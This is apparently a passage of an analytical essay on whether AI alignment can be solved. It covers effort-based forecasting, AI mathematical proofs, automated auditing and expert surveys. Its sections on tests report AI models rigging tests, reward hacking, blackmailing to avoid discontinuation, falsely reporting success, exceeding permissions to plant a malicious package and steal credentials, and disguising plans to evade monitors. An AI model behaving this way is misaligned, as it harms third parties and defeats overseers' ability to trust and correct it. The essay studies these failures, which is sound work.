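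A constant chance of success per year also allows a rough estimate of α. Under the Pareto model, if effort grows exponentially, the yearly chance is constant and equals α times the growth rate. Hisano and Sornette used world population, which grew by a little under 2% a year, as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians. Their 1% yearly success rate then implies an α of about 0.5, and Bergal's half-life implies about 0.3. Both are higher than the 0.18 in the worked example, which would make the example somewhat pessimistic about each tenfold increase in effort. However, the number of conjectures grew about as fast as the population, so the effort devoted to each may hardly have grown. In that case, an extra year of work on an old conjecture was about as likely to succeed as a year on a new one, and returns did not diminish as either distribution assumes.

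### How AI's proofs weaken the base rates

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had stood since 1946. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes it as the first historically significant proof from an AI model. That month, Google DeepMind researchers reported that an agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. By November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, after what Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) calls a 167-year hunt. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

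One famous proof could be luck, so a large batch of results is better evidence that the rate has changed. In October OpenAI released 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems it gave to an internal model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* describes them as solutions to, or significant progress on, open problems. At the old rate of 1% a year, 4,000 problems would produce about 40 solutions in a year, whereas these results took only weeks. The comparison is loose, since some of the results are partial and the 4,000 problems are not a sample of famous conjectures, but the gap is too large to be explained by these differences.

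These proofs cast doubt on the forecasting model's assumption that all effort is interchangeable, as well as on the rate per year. On average, each result took computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by a publicly available AI model. If an hour of AI work counted the same as an hour of human work, the total effort on these problems would barely have increased, and the forecasting model would have predicted almost no new solutions. A problem can evidently have a much lower threshold for a new kind of worker than for human mathematicians. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said that OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis used many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. Decades of human failure on such a problem are poor evidence about how long an AI system would need.

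This is a reason to be more hopeful about alignment, though how much more is unclear. OpenAI announced no result from its model on about nine-tenths of the problems, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that the company has not disclosed which problems these were. The successes may be concentrated among problems that suit AI. Quanta Magazine reports that Erdős problems suit AI because most belong to areas of mathematics that language models handle comparatively well.

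Mathematics also has a reliable way to recognise success. Several programs checked the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, and independent mathematicians confirmed the result a day after its release. No comparable program can check a claim that a superintelligence is aligned. The old base rates are now of little use for estimating how soon alignment might be solved, but the new rate in mathematics can't simply replace them.

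### When another unit of effort is no longer worth it

A probability of success does not tell anyone when to stop. In a second essay, Cotton-Barratt compares spending a dollar on research now with investing it for a year and spending it on research then. Let *B* be the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, and write the chance that the extra dollar succeeds as *k*/*z*. Under the log-uniform model, *k* is the probability of success by some upper limit *y*, divided by ln(*y*/*z*). Spending now is worth *kB*/*z*, while waiting earns interest at a rate *i*. The two are equal when

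*z* = *kB*/*i*

More research is worthwhile until past spending reaches this level, after which funders should save the money for later. With 3% interest and a *k* of 1/15, the level is about twice the benefit that a solution would produce in a year. That value of *k* roughly fits an even chance of success within 1,000 times the work so far.

In a variant for fields that other people also fund, an extra dollar is worth roughly *pB*/(*R* ln(*y*/*z*)), where *p* is the chance of success by the time total resources reach *y*, *B* is the annual benefit of success, *R* is current annual spending and *z* is the resources spent so far. Cotton-Barratt applies this to fusion, assuming $5 billion of annual spending, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year and a 50% chance of success within 100 times the resources spent so far. An extra dollar then produces about $22 of benefit, which would suggest that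 the world spends too little on fusion.

These calculations assume that somebody will probably solve the problem eventually and that extra work brings the date forward. Alignment is different if a solution after the deadline is useless. Let *W* be the total effort that people will have made by the deadline, and *V* the value of succeeding in time. An extra unit of effort then has an expected value of

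*pV* / (*W* ln(*y*/*z*))

where *p* is now the probability that the problem is solvable. A funder should stop adding effort when this falls below the expected value of the best alternative use of the same unit.

In the worked example, 1% more effort by the deadline raises the chance of success by about 0.1 percentage points. Suppose that this costs $100 million, and that spending the same money on preventing pandemics would reduce the chance of an equally bad catastrophe by 0.05 points. Then alignment is the better use of the money. After a tenfold increase in effort has failed, 1% more effort costs $1 billion and raises the chance of success by about 0.13 points, so $100 million raises it by only 0.013. The money should then go to preventing pandemics, even though the next tenfold increase in alignment effort is more likely to succeed than the last one was. The rule applies to the last dollar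 spent, so it would normally lead funders to cut back gradually, because *W* shrinks as they withdraw and each remaining dollar becomes more valuable.

If the value at stake, *V*, includes the survival of humanity, almost any chance of success justifies almost any amount of effort, so researchers who checked only whether the expected benefit justified the effort would have almost no reason to stop. This is why alignment research should be compared with other uses of the same resources. Work on preventing pandemics or nuclear war, or on slowing AI development, may protect the same future. When two uses have the same stakes, *V* cancels, and the comparison depends on how much each reduces the risk.

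Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used this method to compare safety work for two scenarios, one in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years and one in which it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. The median estimate from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute was that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival. But they expected a late-arriving AI to receive ten times as much safety work in total, which made each unit of that work less valuable, and they thought current work would be 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario. Multiplying 0.22 by 10 and by 1.5 gives 3.3, so by these estimates work for the early scenario was about three times as valuable.

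A close deadline is a reason to give up on alignment only if no plausible amount of work could solve the problem in time. Otherwise, although less time lowers the overall chance of success, it also means fewer person-years of work before the deadline, so each one adds more to that chance.

### Where the model breaks down

Much alignment research is useful even if it doesn't solve the whole problem. A method that makes models lie less, for example, helps even if nobody aligns a superintelligence. Cotton-Barratt also considered fields made up of many separate problems, each with its own difficulty and benefit, and found that total benefits still tend to grow roughly with the logarithm of effort. In one simulation, 100 equally valuable problems each needed 5% more work than the one before, and researchers worked on all the unsolved ones in parallel. After 1,000 units of effort, the rate of return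 was about a quarter of what it had been after 200, close to the fifth that a logarithmic rule predicts.

Partial progress weakens the case for abandoning the whole field, but research still has diminishing returns. If a funder includes the benefits of partial progress in an estimate used to decide whether to continue, then reports that estimate as the chance of solving alignment, the research will look closer to its goal than it is.

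A year of work by someone who understands the problem may also be worth ten by someone who doesn't, and work done long before the first dangerous systems exist may be irrelevant to them. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, which uses similar reasoning to forecast human-level AI, measures past effort by time, number of researchers and computing power. For alignment, these measures could give very different estimates of past effort, because a field might have existed for decades but used only a tiny share of the computing power that AI researchers will eventually bring to it.

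If AI systems do most alignment work just before the deadline, an extra year of human work now adds almost nothing to the total. Its value would come mainly from improving the later work, by training people or finding ways to check what the AI systems produce. Cotton-Barratt modelled the extreme case, in which a 1% increase in the work done so far leads to 1% more work at every later date. With the same researchers' estimates, this reversed the earlier result and made work aimed at AI arriving late about 1.5 times as valuable as work aimed at AI arriving early. The decision to stop can therefore depend more on whether current work makes later work more effective than on how hard the problem is.

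The most important objection for alignment is that one subproblem may account for nearly all the difficulty. If researchers solved nine subproblems out of ten, counting them would suggest that the field was almost finished, even if the tenth needed a hundred times more work than the rest combined. Reducing well-understood faults such as sycophancy may be the easy part, while most of the difficulty could lie in checking whether a system more capable than its overseers is hiding its aims.

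Continuing can be more attractive if little past effort went into the decisive subproblem. Suppose that subproblem received only a twentieth of all alignment effort. Increasing the effort on it tenfold would require additional work equal to less than half of the field's total so far, whereas increasing the whole field's effort tenfold would require nine times that total. The field's long record of failure would be weak evidence that the subproblem can't be solved, since hardly anyone had worked on it. Before using the model to decide whether to stop, researchers would need to identify the part they think is hardest and count only the effort that went into it. A milestone for that part would also be more informative than the field's total effort.

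## What tests of current AI systems show about progress

Tests of current AI models are the most direct evidence of whether alignment research is working. They show large improvements since early 2025, mostly on faults that people can recognise. It is much less certain that the same methods will work on systems whose actions people can't follow, or that AI can do the research needed to find out.

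### Automated auditing and the improvement of 2025

The case for optimism rests largely on automated auditing, in which one AI model tries to make another misbehave and a third grades the transcript. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike explains that developers give the auditing model a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or a system that faces shutdown unless it harms people. Leike calls this method very imperfect but the best measure of alignment so far.

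By this measure, models improved quickly in 2025. Leike began the year worried about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Developers were using far more of it than before, and several of the first models trained this way behaved badly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often rigged the tests of its own code, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most such models would blackmail people in experiments to avoid being discontinued. Leike described his concerns in a memo to colleagues at Anthropic, which he now says aged badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, was much better aligned than Anthropic's May models, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5.

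The fixes were simple. One of the worst faults was agentic misalignment, in which a model pursues aims of its own while carrying out a task. Anthropic added some training examples, some reinforcement learning tasks and some synthetic data for the model that scores outputs during training. Agentic misalignment fell to essentially zero in the company's audits with Sonnet 4.5 and had stayed there when Leike wrote in January 2026. That result covers only the scenarios in those audits, and Anthropic (2026) was still searching for new examples in models from six developers that summer. Leike also notes that it would be fairly easy to train an equally capable but evil version of Claude. Developers evidently have a lot of control over how today's models behave.

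Anthropic has partly checked whether the models behave well in audits only because they have learned to recognise them. It found that one training dataset was making Opus 4.5 much more likely to notice that it was being tested, and removed that dataset. The model then misbehaved less, whereas it should have misbehaved more if it had only been acting. Leike concludes that evaluation awareness has some effect but is small compared with the overall improvement, though he doesn't vouch for other companies' models.

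Leike also says this is alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read what the models produce. They rely on this to write training data, check transcripts and judge whether a fix has worked. Once models act in ways people don't understand, developers would be trying to raise a score on a test they couldn't read or fully trust. Anthropic's work on hard-to-grade tasks was meant to prepare for this, but it has stalled, and the team doesn't know why. Its best guess is that extra reasoning doesn't help on the fuzzy tasks for which it has correct answers, which would leave its methods nothing to improve. If so, the methods might still work on other tasks, but nobody has shown that they do.

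### Why Hubinger thinks the hard parts are untested

Hubinger also thinks well of current models but draws a more cautious conclusion. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* uses a scale from the researcher Chris Olah, on which alignment might be as hard as building a steam engine, the Apollo programme, or settling P versus NP. If developers only had to train away faults they could easily detect, alignment would be about as hard as building a steam engine, and Hubinger expects they would succeed. The evidence so far doesn't rule out a problem as hard as the Apollo programme, because models haven't yet faced the conditions in which the extra difficulty would appear.

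One of those conditions is having to oversee a system smarter than its overseers. Hubinger agrees with Leike that this has not happened yet. Transcripts can be long enough that AI help is useful, but a person can still understand what the models are doing.

Hubinger worries most about training that rewards success over long periods in the real world. In early 2024 he gave this a 20–25% chance of causing a catastrophic problem. For example, training an AI chief executive to run a business well for years would reward it for gathering money and influence and for staying in operation. Enough of this training would probably produce a system with stable long-term goals. If its developers did not want those goals, the system would have a reason to appear aligned until its release, so that nobody changed them. Training corrects only the faults that show up, so the bad goals would survive it. In November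 2025, Hubinger thought that developers had barely begun this kind of training, and so had barely tested the theory.

Hubinger has changed his mind on some points in response to evidence. He once put the chance that training a model only to predict text would make it dangerously misaligned at 5–10%, but lowered it to 1–5% after years of larger models in which this didn't happen. He also expected reinforcement learning to bring out misaligned characters among the many that a model can imitate, and it did. Those characters were easy to catch because their bad intentions appeared in the model's written reasoning. He predicts that more capable models will hide misalignment better. If he is right, audits will start to miss serious problems that are discovered in other ways.

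### Lower cheating rates and less informative tests

The best models of late 2026 rarely cheat in tests designed to tempt them. In December the security startup Gray Swan published a comparison of reward hacking across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 4.1% of the time, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Other models cheated far more often. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

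Twenty-five scenarios are too few to draw much from the gap between 0.8% and 4.1%, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is surely real. Some developers have apparently found ways to suppress cheating that others have not used, or have not used well enough. Gray Swan's report says the rate should be very close to zero because agents face such temptations many times a day. Even at 0.8%, an agent that faced 100 of them in a day would be more likely than not to cheat at least once.

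The same companies' models looked worse in tests a few months earlier, but those tests differ too much from Gray Swan's to show a trend. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests, from OpenAI and Anthropic, took shortcuts or did things the rules explicitly prohibited.

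OpenAI has a cleaner comparison. In July 2026, an AI system exploited flaws in its own evaluation in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

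A fall from 48% to zero would be very good news if the newer model behaved the same way outside tests. According to Forkast, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. Apollo therefore did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests substantial evidence either way, according to Transformer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, in a clarification added six days after publication, that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability.

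Leike's reassuring result about evaluation awareness came from a model whose awareness Anthropic had reduced, so it provides little evidence about Astra. Astra's written reasoning is also much less useful for monitoring than that of earlier models. OpenAI said it would probably not catch Astra if the model secretly tried to underperform on a test. However, Forkast reports that monitors which look only at actions work better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Such monitors are useful as long as people can tell harmful actions from harmless ones, an ability they would lose with a superintelligence.

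Mistaken passes are becoming more serious because companies now use these tests to make decisions. OpenAI has introduced an alignment evaluation that can block models like Astra from being used even inside the company. This is a sensible precaution, but if models began to pass every time, that would be a poor reason to wind down harder research.

### Serious failures that the audits missed

In 2026, Hubinger's prediction came partly true at Anthropic. The company found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup error had given them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get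 into a security company's database.

Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic first took this at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Anthropic later replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, and the model stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue the task. One of the company's newer monitors would have missed the incident too, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake.

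Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. They had never included an exercise that gave mixed signals about what was real and had no permitted solution. After the company built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. This looks like the ordinary pattern of finding a fault and reducing it, except that the fault appeared on other people's computers before it appeared in a test. The incidents were not the disaster Hubinger fears most. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task or of attempts to conceal evidence, and it thinks behaviour like that in the incidents is unlikely in ordinary use.

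Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested the audits more directly. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, they trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's own training environments that they knew a model could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked outside companies to get an answer key. The model they started from never launched an unauthorised attack. Yet Hacker-Opus appeared aligned wherever there was no obvious grader, and the team found it very hard to tell from normal behavioural audits that anything was wrong.

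Hacker-Opus shows that a badly misaligned model can pass a standard audit without any elaborate plan to deceive. It pursued reward on the task at hand, and the researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or sabotage of research. Hacker-Opus is not evidence that released models are this misaligned, because the team left in the cheating that Anthropic normally works to remove.

### Measuring whether a model serves its grader

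Hacker-Opus had learned reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader will reward. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeker behaves exactly like an aligned model whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Telling a model in its instructions that the grader rewards something the developers don't want doesn't work well as a test, because a capable model may recognise the conflict as a test and choose whatever it thinks the testers want to see.

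Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided this problem by changing what the model believed. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, while the other read the reverse. Both copies then did the same task, and the difference in their behaviour showed whose wishes the model followed. The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom the model had been trained to please each time.

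They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run. In one task, the model had to either keep a promise to be honest with a supervisor or break it to finish the work. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had read that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had read that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The grader's supposed preference therefore made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. Across 14 coding evaluations, late versions also followed the grader's supposed preferences more than early ones did on trivial matters such as which quotation marks to use, though the strength of the trend varied.

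These versions of o3 had no safety training, and o3 is now an old model, so the experiment cannot show how common reward-seeking is in current products. The result matters because developers are still increasing reinforcement learning, and guessing what the grader will reward works in almost every training task. The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal is to train it on cases where that goal leads to the wrong answer. This remedy fails for a reward-seeker that guesses its grader correctly, because it never gives a wrong answer for training to correct.

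This is more relevant to superintelligence than a cheating rate is, because a reward-seeker behaves well only as long as a competent grader is watching. People will be least able to provide one when the system is more capable than they are. Højmark and colleagues found that such a system's good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence that it wouldn't act against its makers, though they did not find that it would.

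Hubinger mainly hopes to keep tests informative through interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. A more capable model can act more convincingly in an audit, but it is not obviously better at keeping awareness of the audit out of its internal activity. There are early signs that this approach works. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic monitor that found traces of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the model never mentioned a grader.

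### Whether AI can do the research

Leike would leave the problem of aligning a superintelligence to an automated researcher that people trusted more than themselves. If humans could eventually solve it, then so could a model of equal ability, which could run as many copies and work without sleep. This argument won't reassure anyone who thinks the problem is beyond human researchers.

During 2025, Claude came to write nearly all the research code on Leike's team and read most of the transcripts. In an informal poll, the team's managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff rather than lose their AI tools. Leike concedes that models may lack research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, but thinks they can make up for much of this by trying more ideas. A model could test many more ideas than a person would, discard the failures and repeat the most interesting results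 several times to confirm them.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested this on a problem that stands in for humans supervising a smarter AI. A small, weak model labels the training data for a larger, stronger one, and the aim is for the stronger model to do as well as if the labels had been correct. The score is the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance with correct labels. If the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model would get 80% with correct labels but gets 65% with the weak model's labels, the score is 0.25. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

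That is an impressive result, but 0.97 probably overstates it. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and they exploited this in ways none of the researchers had predicted. For instance, an agent could change its answer to a single test question, see whether the score went up, and learn the correct answer. The agents also selected runs that had scored well by luck. The best method worked on new datasets in mathematics and coding, but another did well only in mathematics. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The team suspects it didn't adapt the method well enough.

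The August experiment in which Claude agents beat the ideas of 28 human researchers was better protected against such tricks. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) kept one benchmark for each fault entirely hidden from the agents and had other models check each method's code for rule-breaking. The agents' best methods closed 96% of the gap to a perfect score for reward hacking and 82% for deception, but only 26% for sycophancy. For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. Most of it was resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance, but in a few cases an agent disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer.

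Most of those tests used small models, but Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to the real plan, in which one generation of AI aligns the next. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had received little alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, using about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

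This is the strongest evidence so far that AI could take over a large part of alignment work. But Sonnet 5's target was the same kind of audit that failed to warn of the Mythos 5 incident and that Hacker-Opus could pass. Chen and colleagues also warn that the agents have no target when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from having ideas to designing good tests. This suggests that researchers could stop working on measurable problems, hand those to AI, and keep working on what to measure.

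### How automated research could fail

Bowkis and colleagues concentrate on mistakes by honest agents, but the agents could also be misaligned and sabotage the work. The plan is therefore somewhat circular, because people need a trustworthy AI researcher before they have solved the problem of making AI trustworthy. One response is what Hubinger calls control, which means restricting and monitoring the agents so closely that even a misaligned one would find it hard to do damage. He presents it as a second layer of defence that works only up to some level of capability.

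Unnoticed mistakes could be worse when AI systems make them. Researchers know roughly what human errors look like, but few would think to check whether an AI had named a file something like "scheming_test", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. AI agents also tend to hide failure when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. People can catch this in coding because they know the tasks are impossible, but in alignment research nobody knows in advance which questions have answers.

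Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes. A reader commenting on *Alignment is not solved* argues that human science is trustworthy because different groups make different errors and criticise each other, not because individual scientists have good judgement. A thousand copies of Claude would correct each other's errors much less than a thousand people would.

A example with invented numbers illustrates how much this matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model is dishonest, meaning that it secretly pursues its own aims. Ten studies each test for this. They always clear an honest model, and each has a 50% chance of wrongly clearing a dishonest one. If the studies are independent and all ten clear the model, the chance that it is dishonest falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and would clear any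 model. If all ten clear the model, the chance that it is dishonest is then about 9%. Someone who ignored that possibility would underestimate the danger about ninetyfold, even if every study was carried out as intended.

The 2026 experiments contain hints of this problem. When Wen and colleagues gave their agents no starting directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and progressed more slowly than agents with different starting points. In the work of Chen and colleagues, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic technique, which came from a well-known paper. This did no obvious harm, because a benchmark could expose a bad method however many agents had chosen it. But no benchmark will show whether a superintelligence is safe to release. Using models from several companies would help, but those models learn from much of the same text, and the people reviewing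 their work also share biases.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. One is to train agents on tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks that people can't check. This would require understanding generalisation well enough to predict it, an approach they trace to Carlsmith. The other is to break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can make reliably, but existing methods have no good way of recombining correlated judgements. Neither remedy is ready, though both can be tested experimentally. Researchers could, for example, give agents finished research projects that are missing from their training data and see whether the agents reach the right conclusions.

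### Why faster research brings the deadline nearer

A model that can do alignment research can also do the research that makes AI more capable. Leike thinks models have already begun doing that second kind of research, and that this may leave little time to work out how to align a superintelligence. Anthropic gives a similar reason for automating alignment work, saying that safety research has to keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

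Whether automation helps therefore depends on which kind of research it speeds up more. If superintelligence is eight years away at the current pace and alignment researchers produce one unit of work a year, they will finish eight units in time. If AI makes both capability and alignment research four times faster, superintelligence arrives in two years and alignment researchers still finish eight units. But if AI makes capability research four times faster and only doubles the speed of alignment research, they finish four units, half as many as they would have without automation.

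There is reason to fear the second case. AI agents do best when they can measure the result they want and try again within hours, which is usually possible in capability research. The agents in the August experiment could test hundreds of ideas because each needed only about half an hour of training on a single chip. Chen and colleagues expect harder alignment failures to appear only when models work for days at a time, which would make every test slow and expensive. They are more worried that alignment research will improve more slowly than capability than that it will stop.

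Even equal acceleration would have a drawback, because people don't speed up. In the example, reviewers would have two years instead of eight to read the safety assessments, argue about them and notice that ten studies shared an assumption. Hubinger gives further reasons why people can't just wait for AI to do the research. Automation will probably be gradual, so the hard problems may arrive while researchers still have to do much of the work themselves, and people who have never worked on those problems will struggle to judge whether an AI has solved them. Companies could improve the odds by giving alignment a larger share of their AI labour, but that would leave less computing time for getting ahead of their competitors.

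## What researchers and forecasters expect

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting, surveyed attendees, who lead organisations or influence thinking on AI safety and other threats to humanity's survival. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers publicly. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent expected an even chance of AGI by 2033. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

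That 25% does not imply a 75% chance of solving alignment. Respondents could give a low number because they expect alignment to succeed, or because they expect governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. They could also give a high number because they fear a dictator with obedient AI. Respondents also interpreted the question differently. One didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they are today no longer existed.

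The organisers didn't ask whether alignment would be solved, but attendees disagreed about it in memos they wrote for the meeting. Some thought it could be solvable and that developers had largely dealt with the worrying signs in models trained by reinforcement learning. Others thought current models were meaningfully misaligned, and that this would be dangerous in more capable ones. They also disagreed about whether automated alignment research was a real strategy or just a hope.

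### Why a low priority is not a vote to stop

The survey's respondents also gave alignment surprisingly low priority for more resources. On a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"), they rated misaligned AI takeover −0.14 on average, and takeover by people using AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state, +0.78. Asked to pick up to three of 14 fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% picked technical AI safety research, which came tenth, well behind advocacy and policy.

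An average of −0.14 is only slightly below "no change". It would result if eight people answered "less" and the other 51 answered "no change". Someone who thought technical research was the fourth most urgent of the 14 fields would not have picked it.

More importantly, both questions were about changes to current spending, so a preference for putting additional money into other work is not a reason to stop technical safety research. AI companies already pay for a lot of that research, and they have much less reason to pay for campaigns to regulate them.

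The wording made the answers harder to interpret. One critic guessed that some respondents assumed a fixed budget shared across causes, while others thought funding for every cause could grow. The critic also complained that the organisers had recommended memos about human takeovers before people answered. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading them.

The lean against work on misaligned AI came almost entirely from people who expected AGI after 2032. Those who expected it sooner leaned towards more of this work. This fits the model of unknown difficulty, in which a closer deadline makes each person-year of work more valuable.

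### What alignment researchers say about progress

In an older survey, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) came closer to asking whether the field would succeed. The roughly 125 alignment researchers they surveyed generally did not agree that current research was on track to solve alignment or that it covered the range of plausible approaches well. They were most excited about evaluations and interpretability, and less excited about getting AI to solve alignment, which has since become a leading plan.

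The sample came almost entirely from a post on the forum LessWrong, and most respondents were under 30. Berg and colleagues work at AE Studio, a company that promotes neglected approaches to alignment, so the second finding suited them. The survey is also dated, because it came before the improvements of 2025. "Not on track" describes the current course, so a researcher could agree with it and still think that a better course would succeed.

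Nobody seems to have asked a comparable sample the same question since. The closest recent poll is CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, with results from September 2026. CaML, a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, polled a panel of 14 researchers and then the readers of an effective altruism forum. Among the readers, 84% agreed that deceptive AIs would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. The panel was split, and one member thought these tools would work with reasonable precautions, unless developers trained models hard against them.

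If the readers are right, Hubinger's main hope for keeping tests informative may well fail. The poll is weak evidence that they are right, because several panel members work mainly on animal welfare or digital minds, and the forum's readers chose whether to vote. One reader declined to take part because the questions were so vague that the reader could have strongly agreed or strongly disagreed, depending on the definitions.

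Individual researchers have moved in different directions. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment, Transformer reports. In September, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He said that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence, according to Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything*. He still considered the risk from present models low, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

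### What other AI researchers expect

AI researchers outside the safety field expect AGI later and give lower odds of disaster, but many still take the risk seriously. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and it published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that nearly 20,000 invitations produced 1,580 answers after screening. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, up from 5% a year earlier. About 72% wanted more safety research.

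That last figure and the safety leaders' answers come from different questions, so they don't necessarily conflict. AI Impacts asked whether safety research should get more support than it does now, while the safety leaders had to choose between safety research and other ways of reducing the same risks.

Small changes in a question's wording can affect forecasts more than who answers it. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about when every occupation could be automated, the even-odds date was 2098. These forecasts seem inconsistent, since an occupation is made of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the well-documented biases of expert surveys, along with samples that may favor people optimistic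 about AI's potential.

Expectations also depend on which experts are asked. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience. Respondents rated their agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57 and industry professionals 3.57. A third of all respondents had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name. People who already worry about AI may be more likely to become safety researchers, but many other respondents have barely looked at the question. The survey included only about ten safety researchers, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

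An expert panel can reduce some of these problems by letting people see each other's reasons and revise their answers. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study that did this with 272 experts from 37 countries. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of catastrophe if current trends continue, but only five if cost-effective precautions are taken. However, $100 billion in losses could count as a catastrophe, which is far short of extinction.

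The experts were less hopeful about precautions against AI that pursues its own goals. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes their comments. Several doubted that current approaches were sufficient, and one wrote that "we have no unified theory" of how such goals emerge or how to mitigate them.

### What prediction platforms say

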